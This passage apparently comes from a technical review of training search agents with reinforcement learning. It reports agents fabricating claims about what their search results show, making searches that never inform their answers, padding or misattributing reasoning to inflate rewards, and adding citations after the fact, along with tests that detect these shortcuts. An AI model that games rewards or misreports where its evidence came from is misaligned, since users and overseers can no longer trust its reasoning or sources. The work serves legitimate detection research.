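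*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this evidence fabrication. In one example, Search-R1 was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. It retrieved three documents about the price, the dates and the handover ceremonies, none of which mentioned Paris. It then wrote that the search results showed the signing took place in Paris. The answer is right, so the rollout earned full reward despite the false statement about the search.

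The answer reward and the number of searches both look normal in such a rollout, so finding the problem requires comparing the reasoning with the documents. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do this for their whole evaluation set, and its decisions agreed with a human check in 197 of 200 cases. It found fabrication in 16.08% of Search-R1's rollouts. Fabrication was more common when the answer was wrong (24.14%) than when it was right (7.57%), but many rollouts with fabrication still earned reward.

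SOAR tries to make the origin of each fact visible. When the agent searches, a program retrieves documents and also gives the query alone to the same model, which lists what it already knows. The agent sees both sets of results, labelled "external" and "internal". Before it answers, it must declare which of the two it is using. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,R_{\text{match}}$$

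$R_{\text{match}}$ is 1 if a string comparison finds the answer in the set the agent declared, and 0 otherwise. In the Louisiana example, an agent that answers "Paris" and declares "external" gets 1.2, because no document mentions Paris. It gets 1.3 if it declares "internal" and Paris is on its own list, or if it searches again, finds a document that mentions Paris and declares "external".

When all the answers to a question score the same, even this weight of 0.1 decides which rollouts are reinforced, as with WebFilter's operator reward. If all five of SOAR's rollouts for a question are right but one misdeclares its source, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.0 and the others get +0.5.

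The table shows how often the judge found fabrication with the 3-billion-parameter model.

| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| SOAR without the match reward | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

More than three quarters of the total drop came from the new workflow, although Huang and colleagues call the reward the main driver of faithful reasoning. Some of that drop may come from how the judge labels answers. The judge is told to check whether the reasoning depends on facts in the block of information the agent received. In SOAR, that block also contains the model's own list of what it knows. An answer from memory would then count as grounded once the fact was on the list, whereas the same answer from Search-R1 would count as fabricated. Checking both agents against the retrieved documents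 alone would settle this.

SOAR also improved accuracy, with an average exact match of 0.414 across seven tests, compared with 0.386 for the best rival and 0.372 for Search-R1. With 7-billion-parameter models, SOAR scored 0.448, the best rival 0.425 and Search-R1 0.415. On the four tests that need several documents, the smaller model scored 0.333 with the full system, 0.319 without the match reward and 0.294 without either the match reward or the workflow, so the workflow again contributed more than the reward.

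The remedy adds little compute, since SOAR generated 431 tokens per turn, compared with 408 for Search-R1, and the string comparison takes almost none. Replacing the string comparison with a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, raised average accuracy only from 0.416 to 0.419.

SOAR was also less affected than Search-R1 by wrong evidence in training. Huang and colleagues replaced the correct documents with misleading ones for 5% of the training questions, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Fabrication rose from 16.08% to 18.23% for Search-R1 but only from 4.05% to 4.38% for SOAR.

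The match reward still cannot detect an agent that answers the facial palsy question from memory and declares "external" because a retrieved blog post happens to contain the word "corticosteroids", so that agent would earn the full 1.3. A single declaration also poorly describes an answer that combines a diagnosis from memory with a treatment from a document.

### Searches that change nothing

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a broader version of the problem, which they call tool-call hacking. An agent earns reward for making well-formed searches and giving the right answer, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return.

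One sign that is easy to check in the logs is how evenly an agent uses its tools, such as web search, a private document collection and a knowledge graph. Its choices can narrow during training until it calls the same tool almost every time. Normalised entropy measures this, from 1 when the agent uses all tools equally to 0 when it uses only one. It fell steadily for an agent rewarded only for format and answers. Falling entropy is only a hint, since an agent may favour one tool because that tool is the best.

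One remedy tests whether the agent's judgment of its search results depends on their content. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and cite the ones it used. If it says "yes", a program replaces the cited results with unrelated text and recalculates the probability of "yes". The agent is rewarded for the drop, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent says "no", the program inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the agent earns a reward if the probability of "yes" rises.

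An agent trained with only format and answer rewards reached a judged accuracy of 61.7% on HotpotQA and 67.4% on 2Wiki. With the same tools, the agent trained with the replacement test reached 67.2% and 78.0%. However, it had first imitated examples written by GPT-5, and it was also rewarded for valid citations and for answers that its evidence supports, so the gain can't be attributed to the replacement test alone. Testing one step per rollout adds one partial scoring pass.

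The test covers the agent's verdict on the results, and an agent could learn to give accurate verdicts while still answering from memory. The inserted passages need not be true, so the reward may also teach the agent to accept any text that sounds relevant. Guo and colleagues found a similar danger in their masking experiments, where rewarding agents for depending on unhelpful passages made them rely on those passages more.

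### Which failures a triple-counting reward would allow

The utilisation reward in Med-R³ rises with the share of facts in the agent's reasoning, written as subject–relation–object triples, that a judge model marks as retrieved. The following is inferred from how Lu and colleagues calculate this share, not observed in their trained models.

Suppose the agent's reasoning on the facial palsy question contains four triples. Two are the agent's own inferences that a drooping forehead points to the facial nerve and that the pattern fits Bell's palsy. The other two come from the systematic review, which reports that corticosteroids improve recovery and that antivirals alone do not. The agent could raise its reward in three ways without finding or understanding anything more.

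| Change to the reasoning | Marked as retrieved | Marked as the model's own | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Retells six more facts from the passages | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Leaves out its own two inferences | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Presents its own two inferences as search results | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

Retelling extra facts is the same shortcut as the copying in Pham and colleagues' experiments. It may be easier here, because a paraphrase produces the same triples as a copied sentence.

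Leaving out inferences is similar to shortening answers, which happened in both the ASQA and the medical experiments. It could do more harm in diagnosis, where the model's own inference from symptoms to disease is often the most valuable part of the reasoning, yet the reward treats every such inference as a lack of evidence.

The last shortcut, evidence fabrication, would work if the judge relied on phrases such as "the search results show", but not if it looked for each fact in the documents. A judge that marked almost every triple the same way would cause the other problem Ji and colleagues found, a nearly constant reward that provides no training signal.

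Refusing to answer and avoiding searches should be less of a risk with this reward. Lu and colleagues combine it with a separate score for a correct answer, which a refusal would lose, and an agent that never searches should have no retrieved triples. But the utilisation reward does not depend on the answer being correct, so the share of retrieved triples can still determine the update when answers have the same score.

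A designer who uses this reward should log the number of retrieved and unretrieved triples separately. The agent is probably reasoning less if the share of retrieved triples rises because it produces fewer triples of its own, and it is probably padding if the share rises because it adds more retrieved triples while accuracy stays flat. A program could also sample triples marked as retrieved and check whether each fact appears in a document from that rollout.

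## Testing whether the agent reads its sources or trusts their names

To test what an agent's answer depends on, a designer needs to rerun the agent with changed evidence. The designer also needs results from the same model before it was trained with an authority reward, because language models favour some publishers over others even without that training.

### What models favour without an authority reward

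Early work suggested that models mostly favour text that matches the question. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) measured how often models favoured one paragraph over another. Similarity in meaning between paragraph and question strongly predicted which paragraph a model favoured, for every model except GPT-4. Readability and the number of different words did not.

Anthropic reports a related problem in a 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Its early research agents consistently chose content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower in the search results. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped. The agents may have chosen the content farms because those pages closely matched the query, or simply because they ranked first. Anthropic counts some personal blogs among the better sources, although most domain-based authority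 scores would rate them lower.

Models respond to a publisher's name when it is shown. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, each from an invented source. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's claim, even though the same user was the source of both copies. Naming two users as the source of a single copy did not have this effect, so the models were responding to repeated text and not to the number of people who agreed.

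*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by attaching different real source names to news stories, papers and products with equivalent content. Several models strongly preferred some sources over others, and telling models to disregard the source had little effect. The preferences also depended on how a name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but 53% of the time under its X handle.

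In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in live searches for products, hotels and papers. They compared items from different sites in the same list of results. A judge model that couldn't see the items' sources decided which of the user's requirements each item met, and the researchers rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others, even among items that met the same requirements.

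These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one. At the median, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% for two sites with no clear preference either way.

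Because pages from a preferred site might also be better in ways the requirements miss, Song and colleagues took pairs of equally good papers or products and swapped only the displayed sources. Agents chose the same paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a preferred source than under an avoided one, and the same product 19 to 65 points more often. Another test hid all source information and restored it in steps. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

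Agents partly used the shop's name to fill gaps in the text. When a shopper set a price limit and the page gave no price, some agents reasoned that the preferred shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price, within the limit, to both items made agents choose the preferred shop's item 3 to 28 percentage points less often. Telling agents that the web address had no relation to price changed that rate by little more than a point.

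### How training can create the preference

Song and colleagues also created a preference between invented shops. They trained three models on 5,000 choices between two products, each from a different shop, and always rewarded choosing the product that better met the request. In one version, one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the choices. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When the shop had supplied the better product in half of the choices, the models chose its product close to 50% of the time.

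An answer reward could have the same effect on a search agent. If medical journals are right more often than blogs, trusting a journal's name raises the expected reward, and the agent gains less from learning to judge the evidence. An authority reward would strengthen this incentive.

Training on balanced data can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the same three models chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product half of the time, they chose it in 50% to 52% of equal pairs.

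### Trust labels that change the verdict

Some systems attach an explicit trust label to each source. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models use these labels. They propose a rule, which they call a contract, that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict and the labels should affect only the model's confidence and its decision to ask for more evidence. They argue that labels can be wrong, outdated or tampered with, and that a model can express doubt about a source without changing its verdict.

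Their test, TRUSTSWAP, uses 1,584 claims from three datasets. Each claim comes with several pieces of evidence, each with a source and a label. The model returns a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information") and a confidence from 0 to 1, and it can request more evidence. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, leave every text and source name unchanged, and run the model again. They count a flip when the verdict changes and the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in either run.

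The main test used 984 real-world claims and a prompt that explained the labels without giving advice. Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts shifted too.

| Model | Verdicts that flipped | Switches between "supports" and "refutes" | Confidence change when all high labels became low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 points |
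| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 points |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 points |

The remaining flips were switches to or from "not enough information". In one of them, two figures from the US immigration agency's website supported a claim about deportations. When the labels were set to low, the trained 4-billion-parameter model changed its verdict to "not enough information". In another case, raising the label on a Facebook post changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. "Refutes" happened to be right, but the evidence was the same.

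GRPO made the shortcut worse in the larger model, although the reward covered only the format, the verdict and the cited evidence. Flips rose by 1.9 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. In the smaller model, the changes were small and in both directions.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to link low trust with "refutes", because every training claim with a low-trust source had that answer. But the extra flips involved "not enough information", and switches between "supports" and "refutes" became rarer. Another possibility is that training left more claims close to the point where a label could change the verdict, since it raised the share of "not enough information" verdicts from 16% to 26%. Su and colleagues did not test either explanation.

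They tried several remedies on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows how each one changed the flip rate of 8.9%.

| Remedy | Change in flip rate |
|---|---|
| A prompt stating that labels must not decide the verdict | +11.1 points |
| A reward for confidence and searches that track source trust | +0.8 |
| The same, with a reward for abstaining on weak evidence | −0.1 |
| A reward for giving the same right verdict under both sets of labels, at three weights | −0.2 to +0.8 |
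| Training on each claim with both sets of labels | −1.1 |
| Both sets of labels and the same-verdict reward, at the highest weight | −1.6 |

Only the reductions in the last two rows are clearly different from zero. The prompt probably backfired because it also told the model to request more evidence instead of giving a verdict when all its sources had low trust.

Training on both sets of labels, which Su and colleagues call trust-swap augmentation, makes the labels useless for predicting the verdict. Each claim appears once with its original labels and once with swapped ones, and the correct verdict is the same both times. The two versions form separate GRPO groups, so a rollout that follows a misleading label scores lower than other rollouts with the same label. Accuracy stayed about the same (62.3%, against 61.7%), and the labels still affected confidence and search requests.

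The method also reduced flips by 1.4 points when the researchers removed the labels, a change that training had not included. When they lowered each label by one step, the reduction was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the same-verdict reward gave a larger gain on the swap itself but was a point worse than plain augmentation on the one-step change, which is a good reason to keep at least one test out of training.

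The gains are small. Flips fell from about 72 to 66 per run, but switches between "supports" and "refutes" did not become rarer. This result is based on three training runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, neither version had a detectable effect in five runs. The larger model's learning rate was four times lower, which may have weakened the training. Su and colleagues report that their trust-based rewards looked effective in single pilot runs, but the effect disappeared over five runs.

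A designer can avoid part of the problem by keeping authority scores out of the agent's prompt. The reward program can still use them. The agent will still see publishers' names, but the designer could try the same augmentation on those. If the authority score is based on domain names, it would reward the agent for following the false name, so the program should leave it out for swapped copies.

### When trusting a name is reasonable

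Most people cannot check a medical trial, so they reasonably consider who published it. Suppose that, on questions like the one about facial palsy, a journal's reviews are right 90% of the time, unsigned blog posts are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree on a yes/no point, the odds favour the review by 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. An agent that ignored its sources' names would discard useful evidence. Filtering by authority also helped models answer contested questions in AuthorityBench.

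Models' preferences partly match the sources' expertise. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. But they also ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

The contract that Su and colleagues propose is therefore too strict in some cases. If two pages contradict each other and neither gives a basis for its claim, the text alone cannot settle the matter, and a change of labels could reasonably change the verdict. A switch from "supports" to "refutes" is much harder to defend when every trusted source loses its label at once. In the trained 4-billion-parameter model, 74% of such switches happened under that condition. Su and colleagues accept that a system that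 passes uncertain cases to human fact-checkers might reasonably abstain when trust is low.

Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view. A sensible aim is for the agent to rely less on a source's name when the text gives it more to check. If a review reports its trials, patient numbers and results, the agent should reach the same answer with the journal's name hidden.

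### Citations chosen after the answer

An agent can also settle on an answer and then look for a source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish a correct citation, whose document supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose document also helped cause it. If an agent answers from memory and then adds a citation, the citation can be correct without being faithful, and a reader cannot tell it from a faithful one.

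Their definition leads to two checks. If someone alters the relevant facts in a cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

The second check used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite documents. The researchers copied a few words from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant but had not been cited before, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

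Some of those citations might have appeared without the added words, so Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, subtract the rate at which a model cites the unaltered document. This matters most for documents the model had already cited. In their runs, the model had cited all of these before the change and cited them 79% to 90% of the time after it, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

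Khan and Bhuyan's main test uses retrieved passages that the model had not cited, so the citation rate without added words is zero. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

The table compares this model with three search agents that other teams trained from it, by how often the citation followed the added words.

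| Questions | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | *R-Search* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the starting model, and *R-Search* was significantly worse on RAGTruth. *R-Search* rewards evidence notes without checking them against the documents, so the reward is unlikely to improve citations.

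The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format, without searching. Once the cartoon summary contains the words, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often that explains the result. The rates were lower than in the earlier study, but this does not show progress because the models, the added text and the scoring all differ.

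### Masking cited evidence in DocTrace

Moving a citation shows that it was a poor guide to the source, but doesn't show what the answer depended on. Removing the evidence tests this more directly. Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocTrace* with an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents. The model selects pages, and a separate program divides them into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and charts. The model then writes a chain of reasoning that names the blocks it used.

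Xiang and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly. They masked the cited blocks, ran the model again and counted how often the answer changed. As a control, they masked the same number of uncited blocks.

| Blocks masked | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Cited | 264 of 319 (82.8%) |
| Uncited | 30 of 313 (9.6%) |

The control makes this a good model for other tests. Without it, the disruption of losing any part of the page might explain the 82.8%. The 73-point gap shows that the answers depended much more on the cited blocks than on the others.

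Xiang and colleagues caution that this dependence is behavioural and does not prove that the model followed its written reasoning internally. The control is also fairly easy, since many uncited blocks on a page are unrelated to the question. Masking uncited blocks on the same topic would be a stricter control. Xiang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for matching a reference chain of evidence but report masking results only for the finished system, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

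### A test procedure for search agents

The five tests below adapt these experiments to a search agent. A designer can start with about 200 saved rollouts, edit the retrieved documents, and let the agent continue from where the edited document first appeared. Several continuations with no edit show how often the answer changes by chance, and the designer subtracts that rate from the rate with edits. With 200 questions and a rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. The claims on both sides should appear the same number of times, because repetition alone can reverse a model's preference.

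The designer should run every test on three models: the one before training, a copy trained on the answer reward alone, and the one with the source rewards. Otherwise a preference that the model always had could look like an effect of the authority reward.

The designer can swap the publishers' names and keep the text. Suppose the systematic review supports corticosteroids and a blog post recommends aciclovir. The designer puts the blog's name and address on the review, puts the journal's on the blog post, and removes names from the text itself. An agent that still answers "corticosteroids" relied on the text, while one that switches to "aciclovir" relied on the journal's name. If the agent keeps its answer but becomes less confident or searches again, it is treating the name as a reason for caution, which is usually what a designer wants.

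Another test changes the text and keeps the names. The designer needs to rewrite a finding, because exchanging the two texts would create the same pairs of name and text as the previous test. The question should concern something the model cannot know, such as an invented drug trial, because an agent may be right to reject a page that contradicts well-established facts. If the answer follows the rewritten finding, the agent read the page. Otherwise, it may be guessing or using the name alone. Rewording the page without changing the finding should leave the answer unchanged.

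**Remove cited and uncited passages.** The uncited passages should be about as long as the cited ones and on the same topic.

| Without the cited passages | Without the uncited passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The citations mark the evidence that the answer depends on |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The agent knew the answer, or other passages repeat it |
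| Answer stays | Answer changes | The agent relies on a source that it does not cite |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The agent needs both sets, or its answer is unstable |

For the second row, the designer can remove every document. If the answer still stays the same, it came from memory.

**One test pairs a good page on an obscure domain with a wrong page on a famous one.** A neurologist's personal site might report the trial results in full, while a well-known health portal wrongly recommends antivirals alone and gives no evidence. An agent that follows the portal is trusting the name over better evidence. The designer should also run the test with the domains swapped, because an agent that prefers obscure sites would pass the original version. If the agent is wrong in 40% of cases when the bad page is on the famous domain and 10% when it is on the obscure one, the domain name accounts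 for the 30-point difference. A separate set of questions should use two pages that make equally unsupported claims. Following the famous site is reasonable in those cases, but lowering confidence or searching again would be better.

The designer compares the authority of the sources the agent retrieves, cites and relies on. To identify the last group, the designer removes documents one at a time, with any duplicates, and counts a source as relied on if the answer changes. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

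| Agent | Retrieved | Cited | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the authority reward | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After: uses better sources | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| After: retrieves better sources but ignores them | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After: cites better sources but relies on the old ones | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

An authority reward computed from search results would be the same for all three trained agents. Answers that depend on no document should be counted separately, because an agent that answers mostly from memory could have a high average based on only a few questions. Even the pattern in the second row could come from trusting famous names, so it is a good result only if the agent also passes the name swap.
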